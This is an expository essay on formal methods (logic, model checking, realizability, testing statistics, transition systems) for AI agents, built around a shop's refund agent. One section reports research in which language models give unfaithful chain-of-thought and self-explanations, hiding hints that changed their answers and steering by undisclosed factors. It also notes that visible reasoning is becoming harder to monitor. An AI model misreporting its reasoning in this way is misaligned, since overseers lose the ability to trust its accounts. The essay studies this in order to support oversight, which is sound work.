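# Formal methods for artificial agents: modelling, verification and synthesis as sources of guarantees on behaviour

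## What formal methods are and how they rest on logic

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for describing a computer system precisely, proving that it meets a stated requirement, and constructing systems that meet a requirement from the start. Computer scientists have worked on them since the 1960s, and industry applies them in areas such as railways, lithography machines and cloud security (ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues, *Formal Methods in Industry*, 2024). Artificial agents are a harder case. An industrial controller works in a setting that hardly changes, whereas an autonomous system has to behave acceptably in many environments, often partly unknown ones (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, 2023).

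In *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis*, the Oxford computer scientist Marta Kwiatkowska (2025) describes three pillars of the field. Modelling is the rigorous abstraction of a system into a mathematical object that keeps only what matters. Verification proves that this model satisfies a specification, which is a requirement written as a formula. Synthesis starts from the specification and produces a model, or a policy for choosing actions, that is correct by construction. Kwiatkowska adds that algorithms implemented in software should do this work automatically.

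Other authors divide the field differently. Könighofer (2023), in *Formal Methods for Trusted AI*, lists specification, verification and synthesis. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues use the same three terms, but their specification includes modelling because it describes the system as well as its desired properties. These differences are mostly in labelling, but it is useful that Könighofer's list gives the requirement its own entry, because writing down the requirement is separate work from describing the system, and a person can get one right and the other wrong.

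An agent is a system that observes its environment and chooses actions that affect it. One example is a program that handles refund requests for a shop. It reads a customer's messages, and at each turn it can ask for identification, issue a refund or close the request. The shop has one firm rule, which is that the program must not issue a refund before the customer has supplied identification. The program is an agent whether a page of if-then rules or a large language model chooses its actions, but the difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants to find out how it behaves.

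An agent is transparent when people can inspect its rules of behaviour, and explainable when the people it affects can learn why a given outcome occurred. An agent can have one property without the other. A shop could keep its rulebook secret and still tell each refused customer which condition failed. It could also publish a rulebook with thousands of interacting conditions, from which a refused customer could not work out the reason. Neural networks do badly on both counts, and Kwiatkowska lists "black box, lack interpretability" as the first reason they are hard to verify. A formal guarantee is a proved fact about everything that a model of the agent can do, and it could hold even if the agent is neither transparent nor explainable. Whether it can make up for the lack of either depends on exactly what the proof establishes, and understanding that requires some logic.

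### Formulas, structures and truth

A logic has a formal language, in which every formula has exactly one reading. It usually also has a semantics, which defines when a formula is true, and a deductive system, which defines what counts as a proof.

In propositional logic the formulas combine whole statements with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→). Let *r* stand for "the agent issues a refund" and *i* for "the customer has supplied identification". The shop's rule is then

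r → i

A structure for this language assigns true or false to each letter, and the truth of a compound formula follows from the truth of its parts. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Logic*, for example, an "or" statement is false only if both its parts are false. An "if … then" formula is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So of the four ways to assign truth values to *r* and *i*, three make the shop's rule true, and the one with a refund and no identification makes it false. The three include the cases with no refund, so an agent that never refunds anybody obeys the rule.

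Propositional letters leave no room for "every" or for the passing of time. First-order logic adds variables, predicates, and the quantifiers ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there is"). A first-order structure consists of a domain, which is the non-empty set of things the variables range over, and an interpretation, which fixes the things each predicate is true of. The logician Alonzo Church observed that a run of a machine is such a structure, as Vardi (2008), in *From Church and Prior to PSL*, recounts. The domain is the moments 0, 1, 2 and so on, in their order, and each signal becomes a predicate, true at some moments and false at others. In this language the refund rule can mention time:

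∀x (Refund(x) → ∃y (y ≤ x ∧ Identified(y)))

For every moment x, if the agent issues a refund at x, then the customer supplies identification at some moment y no later than x. This formula is true in a run with identification at moment 1 and a refund only at moment 3. For x = 3, we can choose y = 1, and at every other x there is no refund, so the conditional holds trivially. The formula is false in a run with a refund at moment 2 and identification only at moment 4, because for x = 2 there is no identification at or before x.

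Logicians write M ⊨ φ, read "M satisfies φ", when the formula φ is true in the structure M. A formula is satisfiable if at least one structure makes it true, and valid if every structure does. The formula r → i is satisfiable but not valid. A formula φ follows from a set of axioms Γ if φ is true in every structure that makes all of Γ true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) notes that, by these definitions, φ follows from Γ exactly when Γ together with ¬φ is unsatisfiable. Many verification tools depend on this equivalence because it lets them prove a requirement by searching exhaustively for a violation and finding none.

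### Proof, and what algorithms can decide

A proof can show that a conclusion follows from its premises without checking every structure one by one, which is impossible when there are infinitely many. It is a finite sequence of steps, each of which either states a premise or applies a rule to earlier steps. For example, if a refund requires identification (r → i) and there is no identification (¬i), a short derivation shows that there is no refund (¬r). Whether a rule applies depends only on the shape of the formulas, so a program can check the proof.

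Two theorems connect proof with truth. Soundness means that every statement with a proof from Γ follows from Γ. Because each rule of inference preserves truth, soundness follows by induction on the length of the proof. Completeness is the converse, that every statement that follows from Γ has a proof from Γ. Kurt Gödel established it for first-order logic in 1930. Soundness matters more to someone who relies on a guarantee, because an unsound system can prove a requirement that fails, while an incomplete one only leaves some true requirements without a proof.

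Completeness guarantees a proof only for statements that follow from the axioms, and some statements that are true of the shop may not. Suppose that every customer has to show identification at login, before the chat opens, but the axioms omit this requirement. The refund rule may then be true of the shop and still have no proof, because the axioms allow a structure in which customers arrive unidentified. Fixing this requires more accurate axioms, not a more powerful prover.

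A question is decidable if some algorithm always stops with the right answer, yes or no. Trinity University's *Decidability* explains that truth tables decide validity in propositional logic. The table lists every assignment of truth values, and an argument is valid if no row makes the premises true and the conclusion false. A table for n letters has 2ⁿ rows, so fifty letters require about a thousand trillion. No algorithm decides validity in first-order logic. David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann considered this decision problem the main problem of mathematical logic, according to RWTH Aachen's *The classical decision problem for FO*, and Church and Alan Turing showed it to be undecidable. New Mexico State University's *Undecidability of First-Order Logic* outlines Turing's proof. He first proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it eventually halts. He then translated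 that question into first-order logic, so that an algorithm for validity would also have settled halting. Because first-order logic is complete, a computer that lists all proofs one after another will eventually find a proof of any valid formula, but if the formula is not valid the search may never end.

There are two standard ways to deal with this. One is to fix a single finite structure M and ask only whether M ⊨ φ, which is decidable because an algorithm can try every element of the domain for every variable. The other is to consider only a suitable class of structures. In 1962 J. Richard Büchi showed that validity is decidable over the structures Church had in mind, which are runs of a machine over the moments 0, 1, 2 and so on. However, Vardi reports a 1974 proof that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the worst-case running time. That is one reason engineers write requirements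 in temporal logic, a more economical language for describing the same runs.

### Truth across possible situations

What an agent could do next matters as much as what it does, and a formula about a single run cannot express that. Modal logic can. Its models are directed graphs: a set of points, arrows from some points to others, and a record of the basic statements that are true at each point. Two operators extend the propositional ones. In the definition that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic* gives,

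M, s ⊨ □φ if φ is true at every point that an arrow from s reaches

M, s ⊨ ◇φ if φ is true at some point that an arrow from s reaches

Philosophers call the points possible worlds, but they can also be stages of a process or states of information. Let s be the state in which a request is open and the customer has not yet supplied identification. From s the agent can ask for identification or close the request, so there are two arrows, and neither leads to a refund. At s, □¬r is therefore true, and so is "◇ the request is closed". If a programming error adds a third arrow, from s to a refund, □¬r becomes false at s even though the facts at s itself have not changed. Graphs of this kind, called transition systems, are the usual models of agents.

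The arrows can also link situations that an agent cannot tell apart. □φ then means that the agent knows φ, in the sense that φ is true in every situation compatible with what the agent has observed. If the refund agent cannot distinguish a genuine passport scan from a good forgery, it does not know who the customer is, even when the scan is genuine. This is still ordinary logic, since the box means "for all" and the diamond means "there is", each restricted to the points that arrows lead to from the current one.

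### The three pillars as logical problems

Modelling supplies a structure M that represents the agent and its surroundings, and it fixes the vocabulary for writing the requirement φ. Verification determines whether M ⊨ φ, either by examining M or by describing M in axioms and deriving φ from them. An observation of Church's connects the two approaches. Given a circuit C, one can write a sentence α that is true in exactly the runs of C, since α only has to record how each state leads to the next. The circuit satisfies φ if and only if α → φ is true in every run, whether or not it is a run of C, so a question about one machine becomes a question about the validity of one formula. Synthesis starts from φ alone and seeks a system that makes it true.

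Church posed the problems of verification and synthesis for switching circuits at a summer institute in 1957, in a paper published in 1960 as *Applications of recursive arithmetic to the problem of circuit synthesis*. Büchi's theorem of 1962 essentially solved the verification problem. Michael Rabin solved the synthesis problem in 1969, as did Büchi and Lawrence Landweber, according to *Reactive Synthesis* (2018). *Reactive Synthesis* dates the problem to 1963, the year of a follow-up paper in which Church considered a more expressive logic. Also in the 1960s, Robert Floyd, Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra began to develop techniques for proving programs correct. The philosopher Arthur Prior had invented temporal logic in the 1950s out of an interest in free will and divine foreknowledge, and in 1977 Amir Pnueli proposed a version of it for specifying programs that are meant to run for ever.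 Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson and, independently, Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis introduced model checking in 1981 and 1982. Clarke and Emerson argued that nobody needs to construct a proof for a system with finitely many states, because an algorithm can examine the graph of states directly. This was Church's verification problem again, which by Vardi's account had received little attention in between.

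### Why a satisfiable requirement may be impossible to meet

For a system that runs alone, synthesis is a search for a structure that satisfies φ. Satisfiability is not enough for the refund agent, because it interacts with a customer. The requirement "at some point the customer supplies identification, and afterwards the agent issues a refund" is satisfiable, since it is true in a run where both events happen in that order. But no agent can ensure it, because the customer may never reply.

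The stronger notion is realizability. *Automated Repair of Unrealisable LTL Specifications Guided by Model Counting* (2021) defines it by dividing the variables between two sides: the environment controls the set X and the system controls the set Y. A strategy is a function

σ: (2^X)⁺ → 2^Y

Here 2^X is the set of all ways to make the environment's variables true or false, and the superscript plus stands for non-empty finite sequences of them. So σ takes everything the environment has done up to now and returns the system's next move. A specification is realizable if a single σ produces a run that satisfies φ against every infinite sequence of environment moves. The difference from satisfiability lies in the quantifiers:

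satisfiable: there are inputs and there are outputs such that φ holds

realizable: there is a strategy such that, for all inputs, φ holds

Every realizable specification is satisfiable, but the refund example shows that a satisfiable specification may not be realizable. This can happen even when the agent has a suitable response to every possible sequence of customer messages. Suppose the shop wants the agent to issue a refund now if, and only if, the customer's next message will be a complaint. Every sequence of messages has a matching sequence of refunds, but no strategy can always produce it because the agent has to act before the next message arrives.

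First drafts of specifications are commonly unrealizable, often because the author has left out an assumption about the environment. One example in *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) fails mainly because the environment may never switch on a signal that the system needs, just as the customer in the refund case may never reply. The designer can weaken the system's guarantees or strengthen its assumptions about the environment. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, compute an assumption ψ such that ψ → φ is realizable. In the refund case, ψ could be "the customer eventually supplies identification", and an agent that waits for identification and then pays the refund meets the new specification.

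They require ψ to constrain only the environment and to be as weak as possible, because under the truth rule for "if … then", ψ → φ is true whenever ψ is false. If the agent could make ψ false by its own actions, it could meet the specification that way. An assumption that is stronger than necessary causes a less obvious problem, since the specification then requires nothing of the agent when a real customer doesn't fit the assumption.

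*History-Deterministic Parity Automata* (2025) describes a related idea, good-enough synthesis, which by definition requires the program to meet the specification only for inputs where some sequence of outputs would meet it. A refund agent therefore does not have to meet its specification for a customer who never sends identification. The agent that has to foresee complaints must still meet its specification for every customer, because a suitable sequence of refunds always exists.

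### The form of a guarantee

A formal guarantee is a proved statement with one of two shapes:

every run of M satisfies φ

the probability that a run of M satisfies φ is at least p

A passed test supports the much weaker statement that this run, or these thousand runs, satisfied φ. Testing can find a faulty run, but as ter Beek and colleagues stress, it can never show that there is none. Even in a toy example where customers' messages fall into ten kinds and a conversation lasts twenty messages, there are 10²⁰ possible conversations, and a million tests cover at most one in a hundred trillion. A proof can cover them all because the refund rule depends on very few facts, chiefly whether identification has arrived, and all conversations in which those facts are the same can share one state of the model.

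A guarantee of the second shape is a proved bound on a probability, whereas testing gives evidence from which someone may estimate a probability, such as 990 of 1,000 trial conversations going well. Ter Beek and colleagues describe the results of formal methods as typically true or false, and assign probabilistic answers to testing and simulation. Kwiatkowska treats proved bounds on probability as guarantees too, for instance that a network's decision is safe with probability at least 1 − ε. The two positions are compatible because the statement that runs of M satisfy φ with probability at least 0.99 is itself either true or false, and proving it makes it a theorem about M.

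Both shapes mention the model, M. Testing has an advantage here because it runs the actual agent, while provable guarantees "relate to the model and not the actual system", as Wongpiromsarn and colleagues write. Ter Beek and colleagues similarly say that a proof shows correctness at the level of abstraction used to present the system. They also write that formal methods are not sensitive to unanticipated inputs, but this is true only of inputs that the model allows for. If M contains no customer who uploads somebody else's passport, a proof about M does not establish what the agent will do with one. Tests can expose such a gap, since a single run of the real agent that M does not permit shows that the model is wrong.

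## Deciding whether an agent needs a formal guarantee

Most software ships without a formal guarantee, so anyone who wants one for an agent needs a reason. The usual argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can check an opaque agent by reading it.
2. Tests only sample its behaviour.
3. The agent's own account of its reasons may be wrong.
4. So where errors are costly, a claim about everything the agent could do needs a proof.

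Each premise holds for only some agents and requirements. The conclusion also depends on a judgement about cost, which cannot be derived from logic.

### Reading the agent

If a page of if-then rules chooses the refund agent's actions, an employee can read it and see whether any rule allows a refund without identification. The employee can't check a language model this way, because it consists of billions of numbers. Interpretability researchers study the inside of networks, for instance by changing part of a network's internal activity and checking whether the answer changes. But *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fine-grained methods often scale poorly and that the efficient ones give only coarse or correlational results. One difficulty is that a network can reach the same answer by several internal routes at once, so blocking one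 may not change the answer.

An opaque network does not have to make the whole agent opaque, though. A language model in a shop would normally output a request to move money, and ordinary program code would carry it out. If that code looks up the customer's record and rejects every refund without identification, the employee can check the rule by reading the code. The first premise matters most for requirements that depend on the network's judgement, such as whether a passport scan looks genuine.

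Opacity creates a need for proof but also makes proof difficult. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) point out in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* that a deep neural network is hard to model for verification, even after its training has stopped. They recommend specifying the behaviour of the whole system rather than that of the learned component. The specification for a self-driving car would set a minimum distance from every object without defining a pedestrian. The specification for the refund agent would set a rule about refunds and identification without defining how the network should read a message.

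### The arithmetic of testing

Suppose that every conversation breaks the refund rule with the same probability p, independently of the others. The probability that n conversations in a row are free of violations is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p or higher with 95% confidence, a tester needs a clean series so long that it would have at most a 5% chance of occurring if the rate were p:

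(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Statisticians call the approximation 3/p the rule of three. The exact formula gives these numbers:

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free runs needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 |

A short record without failures is therefore weak evidence that failures are rare. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) considers a rule that lets an agent act unattended after a human has approved ten of its actions without finding a fault. Those ten approvals leave open a failure rate of up to 25.9%. Any failure during testing increases the number of runs needed. In *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates agents trained by trial and error, ruling out a failure rate of 5% at 90% confidence takes 45 runs if none fails, 77 if one fails and 105 if two fail.

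For some systems these numbers make testing impractical. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a typical requirement for aircraft control, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. A single copy of such a system would run for more than a million years on average before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running in parallel would still need 114 years. Butler and Finelli also used data from a real program to examine whether developers could save time by fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. The trend implied that 23 faults had to be removed before the program was reliable enough, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

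A refund agent is much easier to test. If a simulated customer finishes a conversation in ten seconds and 100 copies of the agent run in parallel, three million conversations take three and a half days. Butler and Finelli calculate that even the one-in-a-billion target becomes feasible for a system that receives one input a day, if each test takes a tenth of a second. They add that somebody must also decide whether each output was correct. A program can check the refund rule by comparing two entries in a log, but it cannot check whether a passport was genuine.

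The assumptions behind the formula are a bigger problem for such an agent than the number of runs. A measured failure rate applies only to a particular agent with a particular population of users. Suppose that one odd phrase makes the agent pay out without identification, and that the phrase turns up in one ordinary conversation in ten million. Three million simulated conversations will probably miss it. Once somebody posts the phrase online, customers who want free money will use it, and the measured rate will no longer apply. The rate also stops applying when the shop changes the agent's language model or instructions. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a study of statistical certificates for agents that carry out multi-step tasks, warns that these certificates depend on assumptions that audits do not test. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out that a record of runs under human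 supervision bounds the failure rate only under supervision, whereas the operator wants to know the rate without it.

Rare violations also become likely over enough conversations. An agent with a one-in-a-million chance of breaking its rule in each conversation has a 63% chance of breaking it at least once in a million conversations.

Proofs lapse too, but under different conditions. If the formal model allows customers to send any message and the network to output any request, a proof of the refund rule still holds when a customer uses unusual wording or the language model is replaced. The proof stops applying when someone edits the code that the formal model describes, and it never applied if the formal model was inaccurate from the start. Proof is therefore most useful where users and networks change often but the code that enforces the rule stays the same.

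### Asking the agent

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and they can also explain an answer when asked. If these accounts were reliable, the shop could simply read them. An explanation is faithful, roughly as Barez and colleagues define the term, if it identifies the factors that caused the answer and how they did so. A plausible explanation can be unfaithful. In one case they describe, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by a kind of lookup from approximate values, but when asked for its method, it described carrying digits, as taught in school.

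A common test of faithfulness adds a hint to a question, such as an answer that the user prefers. If the hint changes the answer, researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 language models with 498 multiple-choice questions. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. Using a keyword count, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this gap as a sign that the models suppress what they have recognised, but it may also arise because final answers are shorter, and a keyword count cannot separate the two explanations. Either way, a customer who sees only the final answer usually learns nothing about the hint.

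These percentages are rough. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Barez and colleagues cite a warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects to existing tests more generally, partly because a language model's answers and explanations for the same question may vary between runs.

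Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used a different measure. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what a language model will do in similar cases. One language model judged a case, for example whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Other language models then predicted its answer for a patient who differed in one or two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. If a₀ and a₁ are the shares of correct predictions without and with the explanation, the score is

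(a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

which is the fraction of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. An increase from 70% to 80% correct scores one third. Across 18 language models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the scores ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations by the language model that had made the decision also helped more than explanations by outside ones, even stronger ones, so they seem to contain some real self-knowledge.

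But 5 to 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. In one of these cases GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run into four men and steering it into four women. It let the car go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it steered into the men.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, found that training models on explanations likely to be faithful made their self-explanations more faithful, with signs that the improvement transferred to new tasks. Evidence is mixed on whether larger models explain themselves more faithfully. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked language models to edit an input so that their own answer would change, and the success rate rose by 12 percentage points with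 each doubling in size. Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend with size among commercial language models, and in Young's tests the training method and model family mattered more than size. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which describes its tests of new systems before release, reports that several properties that help people oversee agents are weakening and that visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide.

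So self-explanations carry information, but nobody can yet rely on any particular one. The argument for proof would still hold even if they became perfectly faithful. The shop would learn from a faithful explanation why the agent refused this customer, but the agent might still pay the next customer without identification.

### What a guarantee adds to transparency

A shop can use a formal guarantee to make one fact about an opaque agent public, such as that the agent never issues a refund before the customer has supplied identification. If the shop publishes this statement with the model and the proof, an outsider can rerun the proof checker without seeing the network's weights or trusting the shop's summary. A proof comes with a stated property, a model and a list of assumptions, so others can see what it covers and dispute it. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, a paper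 on agent security, regards this explicitness as the main contribution of formal methods.

The guarantee only establishes what the agent will not do. A customer who has supplied identification and still gets no refund learns nothing from it, because an agent that refuses everybody also satisfies the rule. By the definitions used here, the guarantee makes the agent somewhat more transparent, since people can inspect a rule that its behaviour always obeys, but the rules that produce the behaviour stay hidden. It does not make the agent explainable. Formal methods can also help to produce explanations, but that is separate work. The lack of an explanation matters when something goes wrong. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, notes that courts consider intent and circumstances when they assign blame, and argues that liability for an AI system's harm likewise depends on knowing why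 it acted as it did.

### The case against seeking a proof

Some people would rather spend the effort on interpretability, which is the more natural tool for diagnosing a failure. It addresses why an agent acted and might reveal a fault that nobody thought to forbid, whereas a proof covers only written requirements. However, it is a weak source of assurance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) examines a tool that describes a network's internal states in words. The tool is trained to produce descriptions from which a program can reconstruct those states, but nothing in the training requires the descriptions to be accurate as explanations. Networks designed to be easier to read are another option, but Barez and colleagues report that they tend to perform worse than ordinary networks of the same size.

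Statistical evaluation can check a requirement such as "at most one reply in twenty is confusing" with 59 conversations without a confusing reply, and nobody has to build a model. Bev Littlewood, a specialist in software reliability, concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest" (Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*). Plenty of agents need no more than that, and testing is the better choice for them as long as the users resemble the test population and nobody is trying to find inputs that make the agent fail.

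The decision also depends on cost. Suppose the shop pays 100,000 refunds a year, averaging £40, and one in 1,000 goes to a customer without identification. The loss is £4,000 a year. A £50,000 proof would take more than twelve years to pay for itself, even if it prevented every such refund. The calculation changes if customers can share a trick for getting these refunds, because future losses could then be much larger than past ones, or if the harm is an injury that no payment can undo. The cost of a proof also depends on the agent's design. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that life-critical systems need formal verification, which is tractable only if engineers design the system for it. A proof about twenty lines of code that block unidentified refunds should cost far less than a proof about a language model.

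### What rules ask for

Rules in areas such as aviation and medical diagnostics often require rigorous validation before a system goes into use, as Cano Córdoba notes. Validation can take several forms, and rules rarely demand a proof. The aviation supplement DO-333, published in 2011 to accompany the software standard DO-178C, lets a manufacturer replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis. A manufacturer that does so must justify that the method is sound and state its assumptions.

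IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard from the engineering association IEEE, defines levels of transparency for different groups, including users, safety certifiers and accident investigators. A certifier may want a proof, while a user is more likely to want to know why the agent acted as it did.

Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, people who deal directly with an AI system must be able to know that they are doing so, unless it is obvious. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026 and would cover the refund agent. For high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, the provider must also tell the businesses that use the system about its capabilities and limits. People significantly affected by a resulting decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Most of the high-risk duties were also due to apply from August 2026, but in November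 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses like these. A formal guarantee could support the information about limits, but it would not provide the explanation the Act describes.

### When to seek a proof

A proof is worth seeking when a single violation would do serious harm, when someone could gain by finding an exception, or when the tolerable failure rate p is so low that 3/p test runs can't be completed before the agent changes again. It is also worth considering when outsiders need to check a claim about the agent and the owner will not show them the network. A proof helps only if somebody can state the requirement in terms of events that the model contains, and if the part of the agent that enforces the requirement is small or regular enough for a tool to handle. If either condition fails, the practical options are to redesign the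 agent, test it more, or give it less authority.

The answer can differ between requirements on the same agent:

| Requirement on the refund agent | Suitable evidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No refund before identification | Proof | Customers gain from any exception, and a short piece of code can enforce the rule |
| Fewer than 1 in 100 forged documents pass | Tests, repeated as forgeries change | Nobody can define a good forgery in a formula |
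| Replies are polite | Tests | An occasional lapse does little harm |
| A refused customer learns the true reason | An explanation, with checks on its accuracy | A proof about refunds does not give the reason for a refusal |

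## Modelling the agent and its environment

Proving anything about the refund agent requires a model of it. Seshia and colleagues list three inputs to verification: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to check. An agent's environment is usually the hard part to model. A chip designer knows which signals can reach a circuit, but nobody can list everything a customer may type. For a car in rush-hour traffic, they doubt that anyone could even define all the relevant variables.

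### The refund agent as a transition system

Wongpiromsarn and colleagues define a transition system as a tuple

TS = (S, Act, →, I, AP, L)

S is the set of states, Act the set of actions, and I ⊆ S the set of initial states. The transition relation → ⊆ S × Act × S contains (s, a, s′) if action a can lead from s to s′. AP is the set of atomic propositions, which are the basic facts used to state requirements. The labelling function L: S → 2^AP gives the facts that hold in each state.

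For the refund agent, AP = {verified, refunded, closed} and I = {s0}. The states and steps are:

| State | Meaning | Label | Possible steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | Start | ∅ | ask → s1 if the credentials are valid; ask → s0 if not; refund → s3; close → s4 |
| s1 | Customer verified | {verified} | refund → s2; close → s4 |
| s2 | Refunded after verification | {verified, refunded} | wait → s2 |
| s3 | Refunded without verification | {refunded} | wait → s3 |
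| s4 | Closed | {closed} | wait → s4 |

The action "wait" does nothing. It lets every run continue for ever, which is convenient because temporal logics usually describe infinite runs.

A path starts in an initial state and follows the steps, and its trace is the sequence of its states' labels. If a customer's credentials fail once and then pass, and the agent pays the refund, the path is s0 s0 s1 s2 s2 … and the trace is ∅, ∅, {verified}, {verified, refunded}, and so on. A requirement can refer only to what is in the trace. This model has no label for the amount, so a refund of £4,000 instead of £40 produces the same trace, and no proof about the model can rule it out.

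The step from s0 to s3 breaks the shop's rule. The model includes it because a language model may request a refund at any moment, and nothing in this version of the agent stops it. The modeller can justifiably delete the step only if ordinary program code actually rejects such requests, and every run then obeys the rule.

Engineers often model each component separately and then compose the models. In the composition that Wongpiromsarn and colleagues call handshaking, a state is a pair of component states, and the components perform shared actions together and all other actions separately. Each added component can multiply the number of states, but the composition can reveal faults that no component has alone. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a self-driving car in which one component planned sharp turns, another limited the steering rate at low speed, and a third braked when the car left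 its path near an obstacle. In a sharp turn, the steering limit took the car off its path, the brakes slowed it, and the lower speed tightened the steering limit further, so the car could get stuck in the middle of an intersection.

### Choosing a type of model

The model is nondeterministic because "ask" in state s0 can lead to s1 or back to s0, and the model does not specify which will happen or how likely each is. Nondeterminism is the natural choice for an unknown environment because it requires no data about customers. A proof then covers honest customers, forgers, and people trying a trick they read about online. But the model also includes environments that the agent will never encounter. For a car in traffic, Seshia and colleagues expect such a model to produce so many spurious bug reports that verification would be useless in practice. They recommend finding assumptions about the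 environment that are sufficient for the requirement and that the system can monitor as it runs. The shop might assume that its identity service replies within a minute, and pass the conversation to an employee whenever it does not.

A plain transition system does not record what the agent can see. Suppose we split s1 into two states, one with a genuine customer and one with an impostor who has passed the check. An observation function O maps each state to what the agent observes there, and it maps these two states to the same observation. *Synthesis from Knowledge-Based Specifications* (2013) models an environment as a finite transition system with one observation function per agent. In *The complexity of approximations for epistemic synthesis (extended abstract)* (2016), a proposition is local to an agent if its truth depends only on the agent's observation. "Verified" is therefore local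 to the refund agent, but "genuine" is not. The agent must act the same way in both states, so if it must never pay an impostor, it can never pay a verified customer. The shop can learn this from the model before anyone writes code.

Interpreted systems are a more detailed version of the same idea. A global state is a tuple ⟨ℓe, ℓ1, …, ℓn⟩ that contains a local state for the environment and one for each agent. A protocol maps each local state to the actions available there. As *Logic Column 19* (2007) explains, an agent cannot distinguish two global states in which its own local state is the same. *Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems* (2011) gives the environment a protocol too, which accounts for events such as message delays and outside inputs. This framework suits an agent with limited memory. If a language model receives only the latest part of a long conversation,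 its local state is that part, which may not include the check that the customer passed an hour ago.

Concurrent game structures are designed for several agents with their own aims. In the definition given by Malvone (2024), in *Formal Modeling, Specification, and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, all agents choose their actions at once, and the joint action determines the next state:

δ(s, (a₁, …, aₙ)) = s′

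If the customer is the second agent, (ask, show valid credentials) leads from s0 to s1, and (ask, show invalid credentials) leads back to s0. The customer's choice replaces the nondeterminism. The shop can now ask what a group could bring about whatever everyone else does, for example whether a customer and a dishonest employee could together obtain a refund without verification. For a standard logic of strategic ability, Malvone reports that answering such questions takes polynomial time if every agent sees the whole state. The problem is undecidable in general if agents see only part of the state but remember everything they have seen.

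A Markov decision process adds chance. The agent still chooses the action, but each action now has a probability P(s, a, s′) of leading to each next state, and these probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that the customer is an impostor and that the identity check wrongly passes an impostor with probability 0.01 per attempt, independently of earlier attempts. Then

P(s0, ask, s1) = 0.01 and P(s0, ask, s0) = 0.99

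and every other step in the table has probability 1. "Verified" now means only that the check has passed. If the agent asks up to n times, the impostor reaches s1 with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 1% for one attempt, about 3% for three and 50% for 69, and with no limit the impostor almost certainly gets through in the end. The nondeterministic model only records that an impostor can get through, so it cannot show how much a limit on attempts helps.

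These results hold only if the figure of 0.01 is accurate and the attempts are independent. If an impostor has a forgery that always passes, the first attempt succeeds and a limit on attempts is useless. When the probability is uncertain, Seshia and colleagues point to convex Markov decision processes, which can represent it as a range. If the shop knows only that the error rate lies between 0.005 and 0.02, an impostor with three attempts gets through with a probability between 1.5% and 5.9%. Partially observable Markov decision processes combine chance with limited observation. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues advise choosing the model that best suits the application, which need not be the most expressive one.

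A belief-desire-intention (BDI) program keeps separate, explicit records of its beliefs (what it treats as true), its desires (its goals) and its intentions (the plans it is carrying out). For example, it might have a rule to issue a refund if its goal is to settle a request and its beliefs include "verified". Because beliefs and goals are part of the program's state, requirements can refer to them, and the shop can distinguish a bad decision from bad information. If an impostor passes the check, the agent holds a false belief but has followed its rules. These records make BDI programs attractive to anyone who wants explanations, whereas a language model has no comparable record to inspect.

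### Abstraction and simulation

Every useful model leaves things out. Whether a proof survives the omission depends on whether the model allows too many behaviours or too few.

Wongpiromsarn and colleagues define satisfaction as inclusion between sets of traces: M ⊨ φ if Trace(M) ⊆ Words(φ), where Words(φ) is the set of all traces on which φ is true. Let C be the real system, with all its detail, and suppose that every trace of C is also a trace of M. If M satisfies φ, then

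Trace(C) ⊆ Trace(M) ⊆ Words(φ)

and so C satisfies φ as well. M may allow many things that C never does. If even this larger set of behaviours contains no violation, C cannot contain one.

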